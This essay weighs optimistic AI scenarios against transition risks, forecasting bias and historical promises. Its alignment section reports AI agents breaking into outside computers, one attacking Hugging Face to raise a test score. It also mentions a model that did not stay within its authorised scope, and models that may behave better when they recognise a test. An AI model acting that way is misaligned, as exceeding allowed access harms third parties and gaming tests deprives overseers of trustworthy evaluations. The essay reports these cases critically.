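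Ratings tend to favour work that nobody dislikes. A story that half its readers rate 7 and the other half rate 2 averages 4.5, which is lower than a story everyone rates 5. Sales favour what people already want. *Moby-Dick*, for example, sold fewer than 4,000 copies in Herman Melville's lifetime. Diversity is also a poor goal by itself. Dong and Yakura made one model's metaphors more varied by increasing the randomness of its output, until about one word in seven was gibberish.

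Doshi and Hauser came closer to measuring an advance when they asked readers whether a story had changed what they expected of future stories. Stories by writers with access to five AI ideas scored somewhat higher on this question. But readers answered just after reading an eight-sentence story, so their answers cannot show whether other writers went on to write differently.

Go shows what better evidence might look like. Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined professional games from 1950 to 2021 and found that players' moves became better and more original after superhuman programs appeared. Players adopted openings that their teachers had considered mistakes. The equivalent in the arts would be a technique that first appeared in an AI-made work and was taken up by human artists because it let them express something new. Artists and audiences may need a generation to decide whether such a technique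 works, because they can't judge it by wins and losses as Go players can.

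## What has to go right while advanced AI is being introduced?

Optimistic scenarios mostly describe the world after AI has transformed it and leave out how people would get there. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that such visions "tend to lack a theory of transition". The survey describes the transition as the most dangerous period, because AI will already be powerful but the laws and treaties to govern it will be unfinished.

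The survey also criticises what it calls the "cure cancer, solve energy" consensus among the heads of AI companies. A cure for cancer would not settle who controls the AI that found it. AI is also unlikely to cure cancer and leave everything else unchanged, because somebody would use the same systems for other purposes.

A few people have begun to propose plans. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, comes from the same team as the widely read forecast *AI 2027*. Tremlett (2026), in *AI 2040*, describes it as a best guess at how humanity should handle the creation of superintelligence. *Summary of our workshop on post-AGI outcomes* is less encouraging about what the experts there had to offer, since the best plan still seemed to be "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold".

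At least four things have to go right. AI systems must do what people intend, no small group must be able to use them to seize control, rivalry must not push companies and countries to rush or go to war, and people who lose their work must keep an income and a political voice. Amodei, who takes most of these dangers seriously, followed his hopeful essay in January 2026 with a much darker one, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which covers AI with goals of its own, terrorists with AI-designed weapons, and governments that use AI to gain total control over their people.

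### Will AI systems do what people intend?

During tests in 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the computers of outside organisations. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An AI system can therefore do serious damage even when pursuing an ordinary goal, if it uses means its developers never approved.

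Developers can study the systems they build, which is one reason for hope. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The tests caught the problem and the company acted on it, but the report is also evidence that one of the most advanced developers still could not make its newest model behave reliably. Tests also find only the faults that somebody thought to look for, and a capable model may recognise a test and behave better during it.

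The time for testing could shrink as well. Lockwood quotes Amodei's January estimate that AI may be "only 1–2 years away" from building its own successor without human help. People would then have to check systems they had not designed, and do so as fast as other machines produced them.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which about two-thirds of computer scientists thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. In the same survey, however, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe such as human extinction.

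### Who would control it?

Solving alignment could make tyranny easier. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, police and clerks, who sometimes refuse orders. The coup of August 1991 in Moscow failed partly because troops would not storm the parliament building. A government that used perfectly obedient AI to run its weapons and offices would not face such refusals.

For now, competition keeps power fairly dispersed. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, writes that it is unclear which developer is ahead and that any lead amounts to a few months. But a small lead could grow if AI takes over AI research. If one company's research became ten times faster three months before its rivals had the same tools, it would make as much progress in those three months as it would have made in 30 months at the old pace.

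Giving everybody access to the best AI would prevent a monopoly, but it would also give access to anybody who wants to make a biological weapon. The forum survey traces much of the disagreement about good futures to this trade-off. People who mainly fear misuse tend to accept more concentrated power, while those who mainly fear permanent tyranny would rather disperse power and tolerate some chaos.

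Amodei's essay recommends export controls to keep advanced chips from authoritarian states, and legal limits on AI surveillance. Legal limits work only while the government that has the AI still obeys its courts. According to cyanbane, in *Soup of numbers and operations*, Amodei also wants the people at the front of the AI boom to be "willing to give away both their wealth and their power". To his credit, he includes himself, but OpenAI removed its profit cap, which is a reason not to rely on willingness.

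### Rivalry between companies and countries

An AI company may want to slow down and still be afraid to do it alone. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. Suppose two companies compete for a market worth 100. They share it equally if both go slowly or both race, but if only one races, it takes everything. Any racing also brings a 30% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. One company's average result is then:

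| | Competitor goes slowly | Competitor races |
|---|---|---|
| Company goes slowly | 50 | 0 |
| Company races | 70 | 35 |

A company does better by racing in both columns, so both race and get 35 each, although both would get 50 by going slowly. If the chance of disaster were 60%, racing against a slow competitor would bring only 40. Each company would then prefer to go slowly as long as it was sure the other would too. Good evidence of danger can therefore make cooperation easier, if the companies believe it and can check on each other.

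The tools for such checks hardly exist. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools. Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that the letter does not ask anybody to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause" but want the option of one later. Altman has said that developers "may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to protect itself.

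Companies have shown that they can pause training for a while. OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer and again in September, and Anthropic suspended its riskier kinds of training for several weeks. These pauses followed embarrassing incidents, so they are weak evidence that a company would give up its lead before anything had gone wrong. In September, Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier" called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to the evaluators. At the end of that month, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

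A binding law would do more, because nobody could gain an advantage by ignoring it. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Amodei's June 2026 proposal for an agency that could block dangerous models, much as aviation regulators can ground unsafe aircraft. In the essay, he worries that policy is at least a year behind the technology.

National law does not bind foreign competitors. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, the two governments might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors confirming that the biggest data centres were idle. A temporary suspension is more realistic than a permanent ban because each side risks only a short delay, but inspectors could miss a hidden site.

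The worst possibility is war, since a government that expects its rival to gain lasting military superiority through AI may sabotage or attack that rival first. The export controls that Amodei favours could give democracies more time, but they could also convince China that it has little time left. The forum survey warns of a "last scramble" for position just before abundance arrives, and none of the optimistic scenarios explains how to prevent it.

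### Income and a political voice

If AI does most paid work, people will need another source of income. O'Neill and colleagues propose a wealth tax and a universal basic income. They quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who expects AI to "make a few people much richer and most people poorer" and blames capitalism rather than the technology. Many economists expect new jobs to replace the old ones, as in earlier waves of automation, but that is less likely if machines can do the new jobs too.

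If output doubled while the workers' share fell from 60% to 25%, a tax of about 7% on the machine owners' income would be enough to make up for the lost wages. It is less clear that people without jobs would have enough influence to get such a tax passed and keep it in place.

Workers have influence partly because they can strike and because governments depend on their taxes. A government that gets most of its revenue from a few data centres needs its citizens less. Many oil states are in this position, with low taxes, generous benefits and little political freedom. Norway is an exception, but it was a stable democracy long before it found oil, and it put the revenue into a publicly owned fund. Its example suggests passing laws, and perhaps setting up a similar fund, before people lose their bargaining power.

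The political influence of pensioners is a reason for optimism. Most pensioners do no paid work, yet politicians in democracies are reluctant to cut their pensions because they vote. People without jobs could have similar influence as long as elections stay free, so their income would depend on preventing a seizure of power.

### How long a delay is worth accepting?

All these safeguards take time, and if AI would have found cures, some people will die because of the delay. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette.

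In his simplest model, an average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence succeeds and everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, this rises to about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching it raises life expectancy as long as the chance of failure, *x*, satisfies:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

The launch is then worth it at any risk below about 97%. That limit depends on the 1,400 years, and would fall to 33% if AI added only 20 years to people's lives.

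Bostrom does not recommend taking a 97% risk, because people could also wait while researchers make AI safer. His next model gives the best waiting time:

best wait = (1/*r*) × ln(*p* × (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁))

Here *p* is the risk today and *r* is how fast safety research reduces it. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ before the launch, which he sets at 2.5%, and *m*₁ after a successful one, about 0.07%. If the formula gives a negative number, the best wait is zero. It produces these results:

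| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

The percentages at the top are relative, so a 10% fall takes a risk of 50% down to 45%. The long waits occur when safety research moves at an intermediate speed. Waiting is pointless if the research is very slow, unless the risk is extreme, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast.

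In the model, people launch while the risk is still high, even after a long wait. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, they wait nine years and launch at a risk of about 19%. One reason is the assumed death rate of 2.5% a year, which would mean about 200 million deaths annually. The true number is about 62 million, or 0.75%. At that rate, the same formula would delay the launch until the risk was about 6%. The best figure is probably between 6% and 19%, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

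The biggest reason is that the model counts only people alive today, though extinction would also prevent every future generation. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) instead weighs the risk from AI against other threats to humanity's survival. On this approach, waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety work would reduce the AI risk by more than the risk that something else destroys humanity that year. Suppose the other threats add up to 0.1% a year, and the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. The best wait is then about 29 years, when the risk from launching is about 1%. Bostrom's formula gives a wait of eight months for the same case.

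Bostrom left future generations out on purpose. He told a critic in *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a discussion on LessWrong, that he would not endorse this narrow view all things considered, but thought it might be part of a better one. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for faster AI development, a position he calls abhorrent in the present circumstances.

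Bostrom cites a 2024 model by Charles Jones in which people should accept much more risk from AI if it lets them live longer than if it only makes them richer. Extra money matters less to people who are already rich, but an extra decade of healthy life may be worth almost as much as the one before it. The case for introducing AI quickly therefore depends heavily on medicine, where slow trials could delay the benefits for years.

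People would also choose different launch dates, because an 80-year-old with cancer has little to lose from an early launch and a healthy child could wait decades. Bostrom thinks giving priority to the worst off favours speed, because poor, old and sick people gain most from success and are least able to wait. However, poor children have as much to lose from extinction as rich children do.

Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would have developers move quickly until they can build superintelligence, then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely. Researchers could make unusually fast progress during that pause, because they could examine the real system and use its abilities in their work. Nobody knows *p* or *r* in advance, so he prefers a rule to a fixed date. Developers would launch soon if the tests went well and keep working if they did not.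 But a company with a competitor three months behind may be unable to pause, even if the tests go badly.

He also lists ways in which a pause could backfire. Research might move to secret or military projects. Chips might keep improving, making progress dangerously sudden once the pause ended. A temporary ban might become permanent, or enforcing it might require a surveillance state. Most of these objections apply more to long, badly designed bans than to a short pause by the leading companies.

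### Why abundance need not bring peace

Even if AI makes everyone rich, some things will stay scarce. Only one family can own the house with the best view of the bay, and only one country can be the most powerful. Economists call these positional goods, because their value depends on having more or better ones than other people. If everyone's income rises tenfold, the price of the house may rise tenfold too, and the families who couldn't afford it before still won't be able to.

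Territory can be just as hard to share. The forum survey gives the example of two groups claiming the same holy site. The usual theoretical answer is a lottery, but nobody has explained how to make the loser accept the result. Money may not help either. In a 2007 study of Israeli settlers and Palestinians, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues found that adding a payment to a compromise over sacred values made many people angrier.

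The survey also presents the opposite view, that abundance makes conflict not worth the risk. A country whose wealth is about to grow a hundredfold gains little from seizing its neighbour's share and could lose everything in a war. Richer countries can also offer more in return for a concession.

AI might also make bargains easier by reducing the cost of reaching them. Rudolf and Florence's *Positive visions for AI* also counts this among AI's main benefits. Suppose an airport wants to run night flights that would disturb 5,000 households. Negotiating with each household costs too much today, but 5,000 AI agents could find out what compensation each would accept and reach a deal in an afternoon.

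The argument that abundance discourages war assumes that people care less about each additional gain as they get richer. But they might still value every doubling of their wealth equally. Doubling a large fortune would then tempt them as much as doubling a small one, and abundance would discourage war only by giving them more to lose. The historical evidence is mixed. Europe in 1914 was richer and traded more than ever before, and it still went to war. Rich democracies have hardly fought one another since 1945, but they have also had alliances, nuclear weapons and shared institutions. Abundance probably makes peace more attractive, but not enough to make disarmament safe.

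### Avoiding disaster and still ending up with a poor future

Suppose people avoid every catastrophe. MacAskill thinks the future could still be far worse than it might have been. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* quotes his comparison between improving the future and making sure there is one. In its simplest form:

expected value = chance of survival × value of the future if humanity survives

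If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and the futures in which it survives achieve on average 10% of the best possible value, the expected value is 8% of the best possible. Eliminating the risk would raise the expected value to 10%. So would leaving the risk unchanged and raising the average value of the surviving futures from 10% to 12.5%.

The comparison depends on the 10% figure. If the typical surviving future achieved 90% of the best possible value, eliminating the risk would do more good than making those futures perfect. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse defend low figures by arguing that a single moral mistake could ruin an otherwise good future. Prosperous societies have kept slaves while thinking well of themselves. A rich and peaceful future society might similarly mistreat animals, or digital minds if those turn out to have feelings. Readers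 who think a healthy, free and prosperous world is close to the best possible one will find this less persuasive.

Societies have usually been able to correct their mistakes. Advanced AI could end that by causing lock-in, in which a state of affairs, good or bad, becomes very hard to change. Dictatorships often weaken when the dictator dies or his supporters turn on him, but AI systems that enforced his rules would not age and might never turn on him. A constitution written in good faith could cause the same problem if machines enforced its errors for centuries.

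MacAskill therefore proposes that humanity aim for a "viatopia", which Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines as a stage from which society is well placed to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. He rejects designing a utopia because most past utopias look appalling to later generations. He also thinks solving urgent problems one at a time is not enough, since AI will raise many at once and somebody has to decide which come first.

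A viatopia would have things that are useful whatever people eventually want, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid wars and a very low risk of catastrophe. It would also keep many futures possible and help people reflect, argue and change their minds. The optimistic scenarios include the wealth and knowledge, so they describe part of a viatopia. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill suggests starting by preventing dictatorship and postponing events that would force civilisation onto a single path.

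The idea is still vague. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that he has "no clue" what a good society shared by humans and trillions of AI beings would look like. He also thinks the strongest objection to his approach is that it is hard to know how to improve the long-term future. The forum survey also warns that keeping options open may itself require a rule that nobody can easily change. It suggests a constitution as a partial solution, because people can amend one with broad agreement.

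MacAskill makes a similar comparison with the American Constitutional Convention in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*. The convention set up a way to make decisions without deciding every outcome in advance. An open process like this can correct a terrible mistake, but it may take generations. The convention left slavery in place, and Americans abolished it by amendment only in 1865, after a civil war.

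A viatopia could introduce cures while people are still reflecting. A government can approve a malaria vaccine without deciding who will own other planets or whether AI systems should vote. But the AI that designs the vaccine may also be able to design weapons or help someone seize power, so developers would have to make its medical abilities widely available while keeping the dangerous ones under control.

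## How can a reasoned hopeful scenario be told from wishful thinking?

Wishful thinking means believing something because one wants it to be true. Someone who wants a cure for cancer may also have good reasons to expect one, so a hope is not mistaken just because it is pleasant. Psychologists have tried to measure how much wishes distort expectations, and the results of some grand promises made in the past are now known.

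### How much do wishes distort forecasts?

Psychologists call wishful thinking desirability bias, which *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) defines as expecting an outcome more because one wants it. The bias is hard to demonstrate. In the American presidential election of 1932, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. But some voters may have preferred a candidate because they expected him to win, and others may have heard only good news about their candidate. To show that wishes cause optimism, researchers have to change what people want and see whether their expectations change too.

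The classic experiments on wishful thinking used playing cards. In 1951 the psychologist Marks told children what share of a pack were picture cards and asked whether they expected to draw one. When the share was one in ten, almost half the children expected a picture card if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them a point. The gap was much smaller in a similar experiment with adults. Averaged over all the packs, 61% expected to draw a marked card when it would win them points, and 48% did when it would lose them points.

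Krizan and Windschitl combined the results from 12 groups of adults. On average, if 40% of people predicted a card when drawing it meant a loss, about 60% predicted it when it meant a gain. The effect almost disappeared when researchers asked for a probability or a level of confidence instead of a yes or no. In five studies of more realistic events, people's estimates of likelihood shifted towards what they wanted by about 0.2 standard deviations, which is small.

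Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010) suggest in *The desirability bias in predictions* that people often judge the odds realistically, but guess the outcome they would like when they have to name one and the choice feels arbitrary. This is a good reason to ask forecasters for probabilities. Writers who only have to choose between "will" and "won't" can pick the outcome they hope for, but they must think about the odds to choose between 20% and 60%.

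Researchers still disagree about how common the bias is. Massey et al. (2011) say the few careful earlier studies mostly found weak effects or none, whereas *Not by desire alone* says later demonstrations have eased such doubts. In one of the larger demonstrations, *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, LeBreton and colleagues (2022) asked 1,116 people in four experiments to identify patterns on a screen, some of which could lead to an electric shock or a loss of money. People recognised the harmless patterns 78% of the time and the threatening ones about 70% of the time, although a wrong answer did nothing to prevent the shock or the loss.

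The bias was stronger when the patterns were harder to tell apart. Raising the reward for a correct answer, in one experiment from 5 pence to £10, made people concentrate harder but generally did not change the bias. In the fourth experiment, however, participants could count coloured dots, and about 40% of them counted more often when the reward was higher. These people became more accurate and less wishful.

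Forecasts about 2040 rest on very ambiguous evidence, so wishes may affect them more than they affect forecasts about next week. But Engelmann and colleagues tested what people thought they had just seen, so their 8-point difference is weak evidence of how large the bias is in long-range forecasts. They also found that people differed a great deal and that some leaned towards the outcome they feared, so it would be unfair to assume that a particular optimist is biased without looking at the argument.

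### Authors who profit from being believed

A company head may describe a wonderful future because he hopes for it, because it attracts investors, or both. Readers cannot easily find out which, and even a sincere forecast can be too optimistic. In a study that Engelmann and colleagues cite, football fans remained too optimistic about their own team even when researchers offered them up to $50 for accuracy. Someone whose career depends on AI may sincerely make the same mistake.

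Self-interested sources can also mislead readers without saying anything false. Suppose a company tries an AI tool in 40 factories, saves energy in 10 of them, and publishes only those 10 cases. Each case is true, but a reader would think the tool nearly always works. Joshi's review of climate claims shows how often they can be traced to a company that sells the product.

The best check on wishful thinking is a measurement by someone with no stake in the result. In the Kenyan clinics, for example, OpenAI had no role in the trial designed to test whether patients recovered better. Where no such measurement exists, a reader can at least check whether the author admits anything inconvenient. Amodei's doubts about democracy and economic growth make his confidence about biology somewhat more credible.

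Pessimistic scenarios can also benefit the people who present them. A campaign group may raise more money by describing a disaster, and an AI company may impress investors by calling its product dangerously powerful. Readers can be wishful too. The disowned MIT paper on materials research spread widely before any outsider had checked its data, probably in part because it contained the figures people had hoped for.

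### Four earlier promises

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told an audience of science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". He also predicted the end of great famines and a much longer human lifespan, promises very similar to those now made for AI. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, by the agency's historian Thomas Wellock, shows that the electricity industry was sceptical at the time. The president of one Ohio power company called the idea "a myth", because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. He was right, and customers still pay for the amount of electricity they use. Nuclear plants now supply about 9% of the world's electricity. The two newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, cost around $35 billion, against an original estimate of $14 billion.

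The World Health Organization adopted the goal of eradicating smallpox in 1959, but for years it provided little money and made slow progress. In 1967, when 10 to 15 million people still caught the disease each year, it began a properly funded programme and aimed to finish in ten years. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, only months after the deadline. The whole effort cost about $300 million.

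Smallpox was an unusually good target for eradication. One dose of vaccine protected people for years, and a freeze-dried version survived tropical heat. The virus lived only in humans and caused an obvious rash, so health workers could find each case and vaccinate the people around it rather than everyone. Malaria had none of these advantages. The World Health Organization, which also led the smallpox campaign, set out to eradicate malaria in 1955 and gave up the global campaign in 1969, after mosquitoes in many places became resistant to the main insecticide.

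One Laptop per Child began in 2005, when Nicholas Negroponte of MIT proposed a $100 laptop for children in poor countries. He spoke of distributing more than 100 million within a few years. The laptop cost nearly $200 when it went on sale, and the project delivered about three million. Governments still took the project seriously, and more than 40 countries used the laptop, according to VoxDev's *One Laptop Per Child*.

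An early trial in Peru found that the laptops had no effect on achievement or enrolment after 15 months. *Laptops in the Long Run* (2025) reports on 531 rural primary schools over ten years. Schools that received laptops did no better academically, and there was some evidence that their pupils moved up through the grades more slowly. The pupils were no more likely to finish secondary school or go to university. In their summary, *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru*, Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues recommend looking for ways to make technology part of everyday teaching, and suggest that AI might help. The AI tutoring programme in Nigeria came closer to this because teachers supervised its sessions and pupils worked from prepared prompts.

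Experts were too pessimistic about the cost of solar power. Rupert Way and colleagues at Oxford compared 2,905 forecasts with the actual change in cost between 2010 and 2020. The average forecast was a fall of 2.6% a year, and none exceeded 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year, which amounts to 80% over ten years, compared with 23% at the average forecast rate. Many forecasters had assumed that progress would soon slow or that the cost could not fall below some minimum, although it had been falling for decades.

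| Promise | Working tool at the start? | Goal | Who had to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear electricity, 1954 | Reactors, but no large commercial plant | No price or date | Utilities, regulators, neighbours |
| Smallpox, 1967 | A proven vaccine | No cases within ten years | Governments, and people near each case |
| One Laptop per Child, 2005 | A laptop, with no proof that it improved learning | Number of laptops | Education ministries, then every teacher |
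| Cheap solar power, 2010 | Panels already on sale | Lower cost per unit of electricity | Governments that paid subsidies, then one buyer at a time |

Money does not explain the differences very well, because governments paid for all four. The fight against smallpox did need money, since the disease hardly declined in many countries until the funding arrived. But Peru also paid for its laptops and delivered them. The project succeeded if measured by the number of laptops, but not by what parents would care about. If its founders had set a goal for reading or mathematics, they would have learned much sooner that something was missing.

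The number of people who have to agree matters too, though smallpox shows that broad agreement is possible. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on the eradication programme during the Cold War. Each country had to do something fairly cheap and benefited directly from it, whereas a teacher who received 30 laptops had to redesign her lessons and got little in return.

These four cases cannot establish a general law, especially since reasons for success or failure are easy to find in hindsight. They are more useful as a source of questions.

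### Six questions to ask of a hopeful claim

1. Is each causal step named? The laptop project had a plan for getting computers to children, but no good account of how a lesson would change once they arrived.
2. Is the bottleneck identified? Cheaper fuel could not make electricity almost free, because most of the bill paid for power stations and wires.
3. Has anything comparable happened at that speed? By 2010 solar power had been getting cheaper for more than thirty years, so a forecaster could have projected a rapid fall simply by extending the past.
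4. Who must act, and why would they? An answer like "governments" or "society" is too vague unless somebody in particular has a reason to do the work.
5. What observation, by what date, would count against it? Strauss gave no date. In 1980 a nuclear industry group defended him by suggesting that he had meant his listeners' distant descendants, and that he had been thinking of fusion. Wellock found no support for the fusion theory in Strauss's papers.
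6. Would the author accept equally weak evidence for a bad outcome? Someone who believes a company's unpublished success story should also believe an unpublished story of failure, or else doubt both.

These tests show how much reason there is to believe a claim today, so a claim can fail them and still come true. Bell Laboratories demonstrated the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, the year of Strauss's speech. A prediction then that solar power would become one of the world's cheapest sources of electricity would have been right, but it would have had almost no evidence behind it and taken more than sixty years to come true.

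The tests for hopeful scenarios also apply to gloomy claims. The forecasters who expected solar costs to level off had poor evidence and did not identify what would stop the decline, although their caution looked responsible.

### Five steps at 80%

If a scenario needs five independent conditions and each has an 80% chance, the whole scenario has only a 33% chance, because the chances multiply:

chance of success = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅

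At 90% each, the result is 59%.

People tend to overlook that each detail added to a scenario makes it less likely to be completely accurate, because detail also makes the scenario easier to imagine. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, even though the second event can't be more likely than the first, since every case of the second is also a case of the first. A vivid description of life in 2045 may likewise persuade readers because it is easy to imagine.

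Multiplication can also make a claim look much too unlikely. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, and gave him about a 50% chance at each, or roughly 2% overall. Trump won the nomination. An event with a 2% chance sometimes happens, but a candidate who has cleared five hurdles is probably stronger than he first seemed, so 50% was too low for the sixth. Eliezer Yudkowsky has called this mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". The correct calculation multiplies the chances of each step given that all the earlier ones succeeded.

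Conditions often hold or fail together because they share a cause. Suppose there is a 75% chance that governments handle AI competently. If they do, each of the five conditions has a 95% chance of holding. If they don't, each has only a 35% chance. Each condition still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all five hold is 58%, compared with 33% if the conditions were independent.

Meeting one condition can also make another less likely. If faster research makes rival countries more afraid of each other, success at discovery reduces the chance of a safe transition. In the extreme case, if five conditions each fail 20% of the time and no two ever fail together, exactly one fails every time, so the complete scenario cannot happen.

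A scenario can also be partly right. With five independent conditions, each 80% likely, the chance that at least four hold is 74%. That matters a great deal if the conditions are separate benefits, but not if they are all necessary steps to one benefit, as when a vaccine must be both developed and delivered. Amodei's forecasts for biology, mental health and poverty are partly separate, so a cure for depression would be worth having even if poor countries grew no faster. Each benefit still depends on its own series of steps.

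Finally, there may be several routes to the same goal. If two independent routes each have a 33% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 55%. With three such routes, it is 70%. Extreme poverty could end through growth, cheap technology or direct payments, so doubts about growth alone should not be enough to dismiss the scenario. However, these three routes are not independent, because a war or a corrupt government could block them all.

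The result also depends on how many steps someone divides the argument into. Ten steps at 90% each multiply to about 35%, so a critic can make almost any plan look hopeless by listing enough steps. Arguments that AI is dangerous have the same problem. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith multiplied his estimates for six conditions to find the risk of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He got about 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%. If this method makes disaster look too unlikely, it may do the same to a hopeful scenario.

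### How scenario builders discipline themselves

Some scenario writers follow rules meant to restrain their imagination. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, held a contest with prizes of up to $100,000 for plausible and hopeful visions of 2045. According to the institute's *Worldbuilding competition*, 144 teams from 44 countries entered. Each had to submit a timeline with at least two events and one figure, such as a rise in GDP, for every year from 2022. The organisers marked down entries with missing years and disqualified those that covered fewer than ten.

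A yearly timeline makes it hard to skip the steps between today's problems and a finished utopia. A team that wanted fusion power in 2040 had to decide what happened in 2035. Readers can also compare the first few years of each timeline with what happened. But the rules assumed the most important part of the answer by stating that artificial general intelligence had existed for at least five years, that there had been no major wars or other global catastrophes, and that the future was "looking bright". The organisers said that worldbuilding is not prediction, so the entries can show what people would like and whether they can describe it consistently, but not whether it is likely.

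Michael Vassar discusses his story "Hall of Mirrors", which took third place, in *Imagine*, a Future of Life Institute podcast about the contest entries. In the story, a company keeps the world's only general AI in strict quarantine, while simpler systems transform daily life. Vassar calls it "extremely contrived" that such a powerful system would arrive so soon and that people would handle it carefully enough to survive. His best guess was that progress would be much slower. His candour is useful because readers can see which assumption the happy ending depends on.

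In *The future of AI*, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, tried to cover bad outcomes as well as good ones. It presents five scenarios with two endings each and lists the assumptions behind every scenario. The Centre has also published its method. Its staff began with 25 factors that could shape the future of AI and reduced them to nine that were as independent as possible. They turned each into a yes-or-no question with a fairly precise definition. For example, automated AI research counts as achieved when AI agents can make the whole process at least three times faster.

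Nine such questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The staff discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, such as an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research. They grouped the rest into about ten stories and asked 20 experts to criticise them. They excluded experts with direct ties to industry, which reduces the influence of people who profit when a scenario is believed.

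This method makes it harder to forget an unwelcome possibility, but it doesn't produce a neutral sample of futures. The staff left out the case in which powerful AI models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. They omitted it because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because they thought the peaceful case was unlikely. A reader therefore can't estimate the odds of a bad outcome by counting the bad endings among the ten, and the centre deliberately gives no probabilities.

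The dates in the "Plateau" scenario, which the centre finished in April 2025, have already made it possible to test. In the scenario, AI models still make basic reasoning errors in 2026, and progress is flattening by the end of that year. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are strong evidence against it. No evidence could yet have counted against a vaguer prediction, such as "progress may eventually slow".

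In backcasting, a planner starts with a goal and works backwards to find what has to happen first. Suppose the goal is for a new one-dose malaria vaccine to reach most children at risk by the end of 2036. If health services need three years to deliver it, regulators have to approve it by the end of 2033. If the large trial takes three years, it has to start by the end of 2030. If the smaller, earlier trials take two years, the first volunteer has to receive the vaccine by the end of 2028. If nobody has received it by then, the goal will be missed unless a later stage goes faster.

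The main strength of backcasting is that it turns a distant hope into something people can check in two years. Its weakness is that the planner starts by assuming the goal can be reached. The International Energy Agency's path to net zero, for instance, shows how many power lines the world would need, but not whether anyone will build them.

Andy Hines, who advises organisations on planning for the future, recommends that clients draw a neutral map of what could happen before they choose the future they would prefer. This order makes their preferences less likely to influence what they include in the map. He warns that desirability bias can return when people plan how to reach their chosen future and stop noticing what is actually happening.

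### Testing three hopes about AI

The six questions give quite different results for three common claims: that AI will greatly speed up the discovery of new drugs, that it will let poor countries grow by 20% a year, and that it will solve climate change.

| Question | Faster drug discovery | 20% growth in poor countries | Solving climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is each step named? | Yes | Partly | Only as far as the invention |
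| Is the bottleneck identified? | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Has it happened at that speed? | In a few cases | Not in a large country | Not for a whole energy system |
| Who must act, and why? | Mostly clear | Unclear | Unclear |
| What would count against it, by when? | Easy to specify | Not specified | Not specified |
| Equal standards for bad news? | Sometimes | No | No |

The hopeful scenario for drug discovery is the best reasoned. Researchers can list every stage from choosing a target to treating a patient, and optimists and critics agree that human trials are the slowest. Companies have a strong incentive to develop drugs because a successful one can earn billions. The COVID vaccines show that a very effective product can reach patients quickly, though they were developed in an emergency with huge public spending.

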